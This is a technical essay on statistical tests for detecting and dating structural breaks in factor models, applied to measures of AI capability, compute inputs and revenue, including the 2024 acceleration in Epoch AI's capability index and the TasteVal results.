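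*Detecting Big Structural Breaks in Large Factor Models* (Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo, 2013) tests for a break in the loadings by regressing one estimated factor on the others and checking whether the coefficients change. The test uses the extra pseudo-factor that such a break creates. With one true factor and one break in its loadings, the two estimated factors are both multiples of the true one, but their ratio differs before and after the break. In one of the paper's simulations, with two true factors and a break in the loadings of one, a standard criterion chose three factors 94.6% of the time. The paper's test then had much more power than a pooled version of Breitung and Eickmeier's. Because the paper's test needs at least two estimated factors, it can't detect a proportional change in the loadings of a single-factor model.

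The number of factors also helps identify the source of a break. If the whole record needs two factors but the periods before and after the break need only one each, the loadings probably changed. If each period also needs two, it is more likely that the relationship between two genuine factors changed.

Han and Inoue (2013), in *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models*, compare the average squares and cross-products of the estimated factors before and after each candidate date. With r factors, this means comparing r(r + 1)/2 numbers, however many series there are. The test works with a single factor and can detect a proportional change in the loadings, but it can't distinguish that from a change in the factor's variance, which Han and Inoue acknowledge is equivalent.

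Barigozzi, Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series*, look for several breaks at once. They split each series into a part driven by the common factors and a part specific to that series. They transform both parts so that a change in variance or in correlation over time becomes a change in level, then apply the double CUSUM to each. The method classifies each break as common or specific, although a large break in the specific parts can also show up in the common part. It doesn't separate changes in loadings from changes in the factors, because it represents both as changes in the factors.

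Duan, Bai and Han (2021), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation of break point in high-dimensional factor models*, estimate a date and do not test whether a break occurred. For each candidate date k in a record of T dates, they calculate

k log det Σ̂₁ + (T − k) log det Σ̂₂,

where Σ̂₁ and Σ̂₂ contain the average squares and cross-products of the pseudo-factors up to k and after k. The estimate is the date that gives the smallest total. If a pseudo-factor is absent on one side of the break, the determinant there is close to zero and its logarithm is very negative. Moving k past the true date adds observations in which that pseudo-factor is active, and the total rises sharply. In large panels, the method therefore finds the exact date of a break that adds or removes factors. If the break only stretches or mixes the existing factors, some error remains however long the record is.

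These methods were designed for far more data than AI benchmarks provide. Boldea and Hall describe two standard US data sets, with about 245 series over 270 quarters and 130 series over 800 months. Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo recommend at least 100 dates, or a bootstrap for shorter records, and their application used 109 series over 190 quarters. Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks might be enough series, but they cover only a few years and most of the scores are missing. Most of the tests also assume that all the loadings change on the same date, which the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) calls a major restriction.

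Even with enough data, tests based on squares and cross-products can miss an acceleration. Suppose an analyst measures the factor's growth each quarter and subtracts the average for the whole record. If the pace rises by δ halfway through, the adjusted growth averages −δ/2 before the break and δ/2 after it. This adds δ²/4 to the average square in both halves, so Han and Inoue's comparison at that date would show no difference, however large the acceleration. For AI series, such tests are more useful for checking whether benchmarks still relate to one another as they did before. An analyst looking for a bend in the factor itself can fit a broken line to its estimated path.

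### Simulated accelerations in AI capability

Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years alongside 30 benchmarks, and each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let capability rise steadily and then speed up by a factor of two, four or eight. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate.
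2. Turn capabilities and difficulties into benchmark scores, discard scores near 0% and 100%, and estimate the capabilities as if the data were real.
3. Fit a line with one bend to the frontier models, letting the data choose the date of the bend.
4. Divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and signal an acceleration if the ratio passes a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter did. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

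The short delay is plausible because a doubling is a large change. If progress on the ECI sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, a new model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, or about three times the usual scatter. But Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden change and note that real accelerations might be more gradual.

When capability did not accelerate, the method still signalled an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At that average rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real doubling by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the method never missed one. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

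On real data, the fitted line bends in April 2024, although that date is uncertain. Its slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale, which is anchored to WinoGrande. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the method doesn't flag an acceleration. Ho and colleagues point to a similar acceleration, by a factor of 1.75, in METR's time horizons. The threshold therefore gives no alarm for an acceleration that a second measure supports, even though it often gives false alarms when nothing has changed.

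### Why a fixed ratio gives so many false alarms

The ratio of two slopes does not show how precisely either was measured. Suppose 13 scores arrive 53 days apart, the average gap on the ECI's reasoning frontier, and progress is a steady 14 points a year. An analyst splits the record at a date chosen beforehand and fits a line to each part. The table gives the chance that noise alone makes the later slope at least twice the earlier one.

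| Scores before and after the split | Noise of 1.2 points | Noise of 2.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 12% | 28% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10 and 3 | 1.1% | 13% |

With noise of 1.2 points, a slope fitted to three scores has a standard error of nearly 6 points a year. This error matters more when the three scores come first, because the rule doubles the earlier slope along with any error in it. No single threshold can give the same false-alarm rate in every cell of the table.

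Choosing the date from the data increases the risk further. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and the best-fitting bend falls where the noise looks most like a change of pace.

### The sup-F test

An F test asks whether a bend improves the fit by more than noise would. Let R₀ be the sum of squared residuals from one straight line through n scores, and R₁ the sum from two segments that meet at a given date. Then

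F = (R₀ − R₁) / (R₁/(n − 3)).

The 3 stands for the starting level, the slope and the change in slope. Unlike the slope ratio, F depends on the noise and on the position of the bend. In the 13-score example, F is about 33 if the slope doubles at the seventh score and the noise is 1.2 points, but only about 4 if the slope doubles at the tenth score and the noise is 2.4 points. The slope ratio is 2 in both cases. If the analyst chose the date in advance, a 5% test would require an F above 4.96, so only the first bend would count as evidence of a break.

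When the date is unknown, the analyst calculates F for every candidate date and keeps the largest value, called sup-F. Boldea and Hall describe the usual practice of leaving at least 15% of the record on each side. This search calls for a higher limit, which they recommend finding with a bootstrap:

1. Fit one line to the whole record and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random and add it back to the line. The result is a record with similar noise and no break.
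3. Search all the candidate dates in this record and note the largest F.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile as the limit.

Each simulated record goes through the same search as the real one, so the limit accounts for the search over break dates. Published tables of critical values are less suitable because they assume that the explanatory variables have stable variance, which calendar time does not have. But like shuffling, the random signs destroy serial dependence, so the limit will be too low if unusually good or bad releases tend to come in runs.

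The same approach can test for a further break, such as another acceleration after October 2025, by comparing a line with one bend against a line with two. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each test when checking for up to five breaks, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. An analyst who reruns the test after each release has to simulate the whole sequence of tests to set a suitable threshold.

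### When the factor is itself an estimate

So far, the sup-F test has treated each capability score as an observation, but the scores are estimates from a fitted model. In large economic panels, this makes little difference. Han and Inoue proved that an analyst can treat estimated factors as observed if √T/N approaches zero as the number of dates T and the number of series N grow. For Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo's US data, √T/N is about 0.13. In Ho and colleagues' data, the average model has scores on only 7.4 benchmarks. If N is 7.4 and the 13 frontier models count as the dates, √T/N is about 0.5. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the estimation error is too large to ignore.

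Part of that error is separate for each model and adds noise, which the residuals already reflect. Errors in the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties are more serious because many models share them. Suppose a hard benchmark has a true slope of 0.10 but an estimated slope of 0.08, and it largely determines the scores of recent models. If those models gain 1.4 logits a year on it, their true pace is 1.4/0.10 = 14 points a year, but the index would show 1.4/0.08 = 17.5. The index would seem to accelerate by 25% around the time this benchmark replaced easier ones. Testing more models on the same benchmark would not correct the error unless it also improved the estimate of the slope.

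To allow for this, the analyst can simulate the benchmark scores instead of the capabilities. Each simulated record assumes steady progress and has the same missing scores as the real data. The analyst then re-estimates every capability, slope and difficulty before searching for a break, so the limit reflects errors at every stage. Ho and colleagues' simulations include most of these steps. Replacing their fixed threshold with the 95th percentile of their simulations without an acceleration would cut the false-alarm rate from 38% to 5% under the same simulated conditions, but real accelerations would take longer to detect.

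## Estimating when a shared break happened

Once a test has found a break, its date is the main clue to what caused it. Models released in September 2024 cannot have caused a change that began that spring. But estimated break dates are often wrong by months or years. A longer record improves them only a little, while adding more series can improve them much more.

### Why a longer record does not sharpen the date

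Suppose a series in standard units sits at 0 before a level break and at δ afterwards. The least-squares method tries every candidate date, fits an average on each side and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A date m readings too late fits better than the true one if noise happens to pull the average of those m readings below δ/2, closer to the old level than to the new. If the two levels are known and the noise is independent and normal, the chance of this is

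Φ(−δ√m/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of one standard deviation, it is 31% for a date one reading late, 16% for four and 2% for sixteen.

The formula does not include the length of the record. Readings from long before or after the break help estimate the two levels, but only readings near the break show when the series moved between them. Collecting data more often may not date the break more precisely either. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, note that an interval for monthly data contains three times as many observations as one for quarterly data, so it covers the same stretch of time.

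If several series break together, δ in the formula becomes the square root of the signal strength. Four independent series that each shift by one standard deviation have a combined signal strength of 4, so δ is 2. The chance that a date four readings late fits the data better than the true date is then 2%, compared with 16% for one such series.

Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, simulated series with ten dates each and shifts of up to two standard deviations in either direction. A single series gave a poor estimate of the break date, but 100 series gave the exact date every time. Precision also improved with more series when only one date followed the break. This would be very useful for dating an AI acceleration from the first few models after it, but it requires noise that is independent or only weakly correlated across series.

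### One date for several series

Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, developed methods for dating a single break in a small group of series. In the likelihood version of the joint estimator, the analyst does the following for each candidate date:

1. Split every series at that date and fit each side separately.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of all the residuals.
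3. Record the determinant of that matrix, which measures the overall spread of the noise.

The estimate is the date that gives the residual covariance matrix its smallest determinant. This method gives noisy series less weight and allows for correlation between series. Averaging separate estimates from each series is worse, because a series that did not break can produce any date. After estimating the common date, the analyst can test each series for a change at that date. Bai suggests first estimating the date from the other series, so that the series under test does not affect it.

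If s is the signal strength, the 95% interval extends about 11/s readings either side of the estimate, the 90% interval 7/s, and the 99% interval 20/s. Eo and Morley found that a likelihood-ratio set is shorter, with an expected length of about 12.4/s readings at 95%, compared with 22/s for the standard interval. The 95% set contains every date whose log-likelihood is within about 3.7 of the best.

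The table applies both formulas to shifts of one standard deviation.

| Series that shifted | Noise correlation | Signal strength | Standard interval (readings) | Likelihood-ratio set (readings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series on its own | – | 1.00 | 22 | 12.4 |
| All of four | 0 | 4.00 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| All of four | 0.8 | 1.18 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| One of four | 0.8 | 3.82 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

With quarterly data, the standard interval for one series covers five and a half years. With four independent series it covers less than a year and a half, but with four series that have a correlation of 0.8 it still covers a little over four and a half years. In the last row, the three series that did not break help date the break, just as they help detect it.

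Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock applied their method to output growth in three European countries and to US consumption, investment and output. They reported substantial gains from using several series. Estima later reported in a replication note, *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, that a programming error had shifted the published European dates by one period.

Eo and Morley give a more recent example with US output and consumption. With output alone, their likelihood-ratio set for the 1980s drop in output volatility ran from late 1981 to early 1986, or 18 quarters. An older method by Qu and Perron (2007), which handles several breaks and changes in the noise, gave an interval from 1969 to 1984. Adding consumption shortened Eo and Morley's set to 8 quarters, although the break mattered much more for output than for consumption. But for two earlier breaks in the same model, the sets covered all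 or nearly all the dates the method allowed.

### When extra series add little

These intervals can be too narrow because the analyst has to estimate the signal strength, and the estimate tends to be too high when the true shifts are small. Bai simulated data covering 100 dates, with shifts of at most one standard deviation. With one series, the nominal 95% interval contained the true date only 72% of the time, even though its median length was 39 dates. With five series, it contained the true date 89% of the time. With twenty, it did so 98% of the time, and its median length was 5 dates.

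For a slope break in which the two straight lines have to meet, the break date is where they cross. Its standard error is roughly the uncertainty in the gap between the lines divided by the change in slope. If the gap is uncertain by 1.8 points and the pace rises by 7.1 points a year, the date is uncertain by about three months. If the pace is steady on each side of the break and the noise doesn't accumulate from one reading to the next, a longer record does help here, because it makes the estimates of both lines more precise.

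Kim (2011) studied panels of many series whose trends break on the same date. With independent noise, the estimated date converges on the true one faster as series are added. But if the noise has a common factor whose effect on each series is proportional to, or otherwise correlated with, the size of that series' break, the estimate converges no faster than it would with one series.

Shared noise and a shared break probably have much the same pattern across AI series. A late release pushes fast-growing series furthest below trend, and a general acceleration of, say, 50% also changes those series most. Estimating the date of the break from twenty benchmarks may therefore be little more accurate than estimating it from one.

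### Testing whether the dates are the same

All these estimators assume a common break date. Oka and Perron (2017) test that assumption in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System* by fitting the data twice, once with a single date shared by all the series and once with a separate date for each. The second fit is always at least as good, so the test rejects a common date only if the improvement in likelihood is larger than noise would produce.

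No simple formula gives the limit, so Oka and Perron simulate it for each application. This can take a lot of computing because every simulated record requires a search over combinations of dates. The test allows the separate dates to be very close together, which matters when the dispute is about a few months, but it does not cover trend lines that have to meet at the break, as Epoch AI's do. It is also designed for a small number of series.

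Failing to reject the hypothesis that the break dates are equal doesn't show that they are. If each date is uncertain by half a year, the test has little power to distinguish a break in April from one in October. When the true dates differ, a joint estimate falls between them.

### Dating the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI estimated the April 2024 bend in the ECI from 17 record-setting models. It tried 5,000 candidate dates and found that progress after the best-fitting date was 1.85 times as fast as before, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. To measure the uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the data, picked out the record-setting models again and refitted the bend, which gave an interval for the date of March 2023 to August 2024.

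Epoch AI also published the scores and time horizons behind its estimates, so readers can check whether one date fits both series. The table shows how much worse each fit becomes when the bend moves away from its best date. This is measured as the number of models times the logarithm of the factor by which squared error increases, which equals twice the fall in log-likelihood if the noise is normal. The fits use the 17 ECI records and the 15 models that set a time-horizon record.

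| Date of the bend | ECI | Time horizon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 July 2024 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Mid-October 2024 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The best common date is around the middle of July 2024, and using it instead of two separate dates worsens the fit by 2.2. The usual 5% limit is about 3.8 when the trend lines meet at the break, so the data are compatible with a single break. A 90% interval for the common date runs from about early February to early December 2024.

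That is hardly narrower than the eleven months the same method gives for the ECI alone, because the separate estimates for the two series are six months apart. The calculation also treats their noise as independent, although many of the same models appear in both. Allowing for positive correlation would probably widen the interval for a common date. It would also make the six-month gap harder to attribute to noise, since shared errors should shift both dates in the same direction.

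An April break would count against the theory that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September, 24 days after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval. In other fields, breaks tend to lag behind their supposed causes. Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine found in *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets* that breaks in developing countries' financial data usually came later than official market reforms. A reform has little effect until foreign investors respond to it.

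But there is little evidence of a break before September. Only two models set ECI records between GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April and the first reasoning models. GPT-4o lies 1.8 points below a straight line through the nine records before September, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lies 2.0 points above it. Those nine records scatter around the line by about four points, so neither model's score is evidence that progress had already sped up.

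The April date also depends on requiring the two lines to meet. Fitting separate lines before and after 12 September, with a jump of 4.7 points between them, gives a squared error of 133, compared with 138 for the best joined fit. Both fits have four adjustable numbers, provided the September date comes from the release of the first reasoning models and not from a search of the data. A jump at that release therefore fits the ECI at least as well as a bend five months earlier.

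Some explanations also fit an earlier date. Epoch AI mentions the rise of reasoning models, but also the growing focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Better training could have sped up progress before any company sold a reasoning model. Progress may also have sped up gradually, with no exact date to find. Epoch AI compared its bent line with a straight one but not with a smooth curve.

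### Choosing the date by hand

Picking a date and then measuring the change in slope can make an acceleration look much more certain than it is. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the slope of the AECI, its version of the ECI with internal benchmarks added, had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.7 lay near the old trend.

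An invented example shows how one strong model can produce such a range. Suppose progress is a steady 14 points a year, a new model sets a record every 53 days, and the latest is 5 points above the trend. A line through the last eight models is 1.2 times as steep as the trend, compared with 1.7 times for the last four and 2.2 times for the last three. If the next model falls back onto the trend, adding it to those three reduces the ratio to 1.25. A later breakpoint gives the newest model more influence on the slope, so the highest ratio is also the least reliable.

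*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) handled this problem better. It measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model works on eight machine-learning tasks, while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs the experiments. A model's compute multiplier compares it with the best human attempt at each task. A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the computing time to reach the same score.

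Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at each frontier model release with at least three models on each side. The largest F statistic was 26.5, for the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They ran the same search on 3,000 simulated records without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand produced an F statistic that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

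They then resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break date again each time. The break fell at GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the draws and at GPT-5.4's in 20%. Most of the remaining draws put it at other nearby releases. The 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. If they had kept the December date fixed, the interval would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months, about a quarter narrower.

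Resampling tasks and runs does not show how much the result depends on which models companies released. Jaffe and Sherburn checked part of this by leaving out the two newest models. The median doubling time rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 months, and 82% of the draws still showed a break. A joined line, which rules out a jump, gave 2.5 months.

Comparing models by their final scores, regardless of how much computing time each had used, again gave 11 December as the best date for a break, but the evidence for one was weak (p = 0.12). A single trend, doubling every 14.6 months, was enough to describe the data. The compute multiplier also broke at GPT-5.2 when plotted against the ECI instead of the calendar. It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it, so faster growth in the ECI cannot by itself account for the change.

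## Breaks that reach inputs, capabilities and adoption at different times

Looking for one common break date makes sense for benchmarks, because a better model raises scores on all of them the day it comes out, but it makes less sense for chip purchases, capability and revenue. A company has to order chips, wait for them, train a model and release it before customers can pay for it, so a single acceleration may reach those three series years apart.

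### How long each step takes

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait for computing power. The wait depends on how much they want.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
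| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Individual projects vary widely. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion should take four to five years.

Training adds more months. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer that buys chips could therefore need up to 15 months to turn them into a trained model, or almost three years if it has to build a data centre first.

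The lag between a capable model and the revenue it brings in is the hardest to estimate, because some customers pay on the day of release and others take months to change how they work. Revenue also moves when a company changes its prices.

The lag is also getting longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to it. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three years, so the lag grows by about four months each year.

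### What it costs to assume one date

This example has three series, one each for inputs, capability and adoption. Each rises by one standard deviation at its own break. The noise is independent across the series, which is more plausible here than among benchmarks.

An analyst compares the eight quarters before a chosen date with the eight quarters after it. If a series breaks exactly on that date, its expected test value is 2 standard errors. If it breaks x quarters earlier or later, the expected value is (8 − x)/4, because some quarters fall on the wrong side of the date. The analyst adds the test values for inputs, capabilities and adoption, divides the sum by √3, and reports a joint break at the one-sided 5% level if the result exceeds 1.64.

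The table assumes that the analyst picks the date of the capability break. Inputs broke earlier and adoption later, by the same gap.

| Gap between breaks | Inputs | Capability | Adoption | Pooled value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 2 quarters | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 89% |
| 4 quarters | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 8 quarters | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 31% |

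Testing the capability series alone gives a power of 64%. Pooling the three series raises power when the gaps between breaks are up to a year, but lowers it when they are two years, because the other two series then add only noise. Testing at another date between the first and last breaks would not raise the power of the pooled test.

An analyst who knows the lags can shift each series back by its lag and then run the ordinary test, which restores the power to 97% whatever the gap. Small errors in the lags reduce the power modestly, to 89% if the shifts for inputs and adoption are both wrong by two quarters, as in the second row of the table. But a fixed shift will gradually become less accurate if lead times keep lengthening, and alignment does not speed up detection. With gaps of eight quarters, adoption breaks four years after inputs, and the test then needs two more years of adoption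 data.

### Letting each series find its own date

When the lags are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from the data. In the same example, the analyst could fix the capability break date and allow the input series to break up to w quarters earlier and the adoption series up to w quarters later. For each of those two series, the analyst keeps the date with the highest test value.

Like any search over dates, this produces extra false alarms. The table shows the approximate false-alarm rate at the old limit of 1.64, the limit that restores a 5% rate, and the remaining power when the true lags lie within the window.

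| Freedom (w) | False alarms at the old limit | Corrected limit | Power at the corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.64 | 97% if there are no lags |
| 2 quarters | 11% | 2.07 | At least 91% |
| 4 quarters | 18% | 2.31 | At least 87% |
| 8 quarters | 31% | 2.64 | At least 79% |

The search gains almost nothing over assuming a single date when the breaks are two quarters apart, but it raises the power from 31% to at least 79% when they are eight quarters apart.

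Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2019), in *Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection*, built this kind of freedom into a method called MVCAPA. It looks for periods in which some of the series leave their normal level, and each affected series may start up to w readings late and finish up to w readings early. To look for a lasting break, an analyst can let the period run to the latest reading. For each candidate period, the method does the following:

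1. For each series, multiply the number of readings in the period by the square of their average, in standard units. This is the "saving", the improvement in fit from treating the series as shifted.
2. Repeat this for every permitted late start and early finish, and keep the largest saving.
3. Subtract a penalty from each series' saving, and drop any series whose result is negative.
4. Add up the rest, subtract a further penalty for declaring a period at all, and signal if the total is positive.

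Without lags, one version of the penalty per series is 2 log p, where p is the number of series. Allowing lags raises it by about 2 log(w + 1) to account for the extra dates searched. With twenty benchmarks, the penalty per series is 6.0 without lags and 9.2 when w is 4.

Suppose one benchmark stays at its old level for the first four quarters of an eight-quarter period and then averages 1.8 for the last four. Without a lag allowance, its saving is 8 × 0.9² = 6.5, barely above the penalty. With the allowance, its saving is 4 × 1.8² = 13.0, which exceeds the higher penalty by 3.8. A benchmark that breaks on time and averages 1.1 over all eight quarters has a saving of 9.7 with or without the allowance, so the higher penalty cuts its contribution from 3.7 to 0.5.

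Simulations by Fisch and colleagues show the same trade-off. With 100 series and no real lags, the average error in the estimated start and end points was 0.01 readings when the method allowed no lags and 3.4 when it allowed lags of up to ten readings. With real lags of up to ten readings, the error was 1.3 when the method allowed no lags and 0.2 when it allowed up to ten. Allowing up to twenty was about as inaccurate as allowing none, but for detecting the shifts, allowing too much lag was better than allowing too little.

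They also searched genetic data for stretches of DNA that some people carry in extra or missing copies. On chromosome 16, the method found five of the seven known variants in every replicate when it allowed lags, and four when it didn't. The theory assumes independent noise and a known baseline, and these records had thousands of readings. An analyst with only a dozen quarters of data should therefore set the penalties by simulation.

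A version of the method for live data can update its result as more series change. In an example from the software paper *anomaly* (2020), it raised an alarm at reading 155 based on one series, then added another at reading 170. An analyst of AI progress could likewise treat an alarm in capability as provisional until revenue also shows a break. But almost any series will eventually have a good year, which could be mistaken for confirmation if the window is open-ended. The lead times in the first table give a reason to fix the window w in advance.

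### A change that spreads from series to series

MVCAPA treats every lag within its window alike. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (Raghavan and Veeravalli, 2008) instead gives each lag a probability. Its model has sensors in a line, such as pollution monitors downwind of a leak. In each period, the change has a fixed chance of reaching the first sensor and, once there, a fixed chance of moving on to the next.

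Applied to two AI series, the method tracks the probability of three states: no break, a break in inputs only, and a break in both inputs and capability. Suppose these stand at 67%, 27% and 7%. A break has a 2% chance of starting in any quarter and a 20% chance of spreading to capability in any quarter, which makes the average lag four quarters. The latest residuals are 1.5 for inputs and 1.2 for capability. The analyst:

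1. Lets the change spread. Before looking at the new data, the probabilities become 65%, 22% and 12%.
2. Weighs each state by how well it explains the data. After a rise of one standard deviation, a residual z is exp(z − 0.5) times as likely as before it. The weights are 1 for no break, 2.7 for a break in inputs and 2.7 × 2.0 = 5.5 for a break in both.
3. Rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 34%, 31% and 35%.
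4. Signals a break when the probability of no break falls below a limit. A limit of 5% keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, provided that the assumed probabilities are right.

In simulations, a test that wrongly assumed simultaneous changes took longer to raise an alarm, and the extra delay grew roughly in proportion to the typical lag between changes. But Raghavan and Veeravalli found that using both sensors was hardly better than using the first alone when the change was rare and spread slowly. Revenue that trails chip purchases by several years would likewise do little to speed up an alarm.

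The method requires knowing the order in which the series change, how large the changes are and how fast they spread. It also assumes independent observations. The order is the doubtful part for AI, because revenue from adoption also drives inputs. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in stages, deploying products and checking the returns before they pay for more compute.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

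Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a theory of how a break in inputs should pass to capability. Let C be training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that AC is "effective compute". The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC).

Algorithms improve through experiments:

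dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate within months. If training and experimental compute also grow together, then

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. With their estimate of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is about 0.9. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons.

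The theory predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

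Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the model forecasts a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 rather than 2029. It leaves out the time between obtaining compute and deploying an AI system, so it predicts the size of a break in capability but not its timing.

This depends on the assumption that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. If people or AI systems can find improvements without more compute, A can speed up while E and C stay on their old trends, and horizon growth is no longer tied to compute growth. The paper excludes this "software-only singularity" by assumption. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth while staff growth continues still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, but that variant doesn't cover AI systems taking over the research.

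The model does not easily explain the acceleration of 2024. If compute alone caused the 40% speed-up in horizons that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported, the growth rate of compute should also have risen by 40%, from fivefold a year to between nine- and tenfold. Training compute shows no such break, and the paper's series for OpenAI's research compute is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale from 2018 to 2025. Reasoning models probably changed how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which the model treats as fixed apart from steady gains in A.

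### Pooling by judgement

Todd's 2026 article *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed benchmarks, revenue, researcher productivity and the price of compute after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Todd combined this evidence from several points on the chain from inputs to adoption but did not run a formal test. He concluded that an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible but that it was too early to tell.

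A pooled test should count the three benchmark results for Mythos as one observation, because they all come from Anthropic's AECI figures. On the AECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Its ECI value, which was about on trend, was converted from those figures, as a reader pointed out. Todd also inferred its expected 80% time horizon, about six hours, from the AECI.

Combined revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of companies that grow at different speeds. Todd put OpenAI's usual growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold and another tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold when the faster one starts with 10% of the total and 6.8-fold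 when it starts with half, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Analysts should therefore test each company separately.

The price of renting chips had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. The old trend implied an 11% fall over those months, so the price ended up 46% above trend. A pooled test could include this residual alongside revenue, with an allowance for correlation because heavy use of Anthropic's coding tools could raise both.

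Anthropic's researchers said Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive and Mythos made them four times as productive, but two informal surveys don't provide a baseline for detecting a break. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times for Mythos, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

Mythos was not yet fully released in early 2026, so revenue growth in that period must have come mostly from older models. Treating that growth and Mythos's capabilities as one recent acceleration combines sales and capabilities from different models.

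### What the order of breaks says about cause

If chip purchases or training compute speed up first and capability follows after a plausible lag, more compute is a natural explanation. If capability speeds up while inputs stay on trend, better algorithms are more likely. Both inferences require precise dates for the breaks. The 90% interval for the ECI's bend in 2024 spans 17 months, equivalent to a standard error of about five months. If two series with independent errors of that size break six months apart, the estimated dates will be in the wrong order about one time in five.

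Publication delays can also reverse the apparent order of the breaks. A benchmark score often appears on the day a model is released, while data on inputs arrive later. Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips, but that Nvidia's latest accounts, which ran to July, included no Rubin sales. Epoch AI tracks data centres through permits and satellite images, which come at irregular intervals, and by default assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. A site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when the records first show it above one gigawatt. Analysts should therefore date inputs by when the chips began operating, and revise those dates as records improve.

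Anticipation can make spending break before public benchmark scores do, even when capability advanced first. A developer sees how good its next model is months before the public does, and it may order more chips because of what it sees. Comparing compute in use with capability dated to the end of training would avoid some of this confusion, but outsiders rarely know when training ended.

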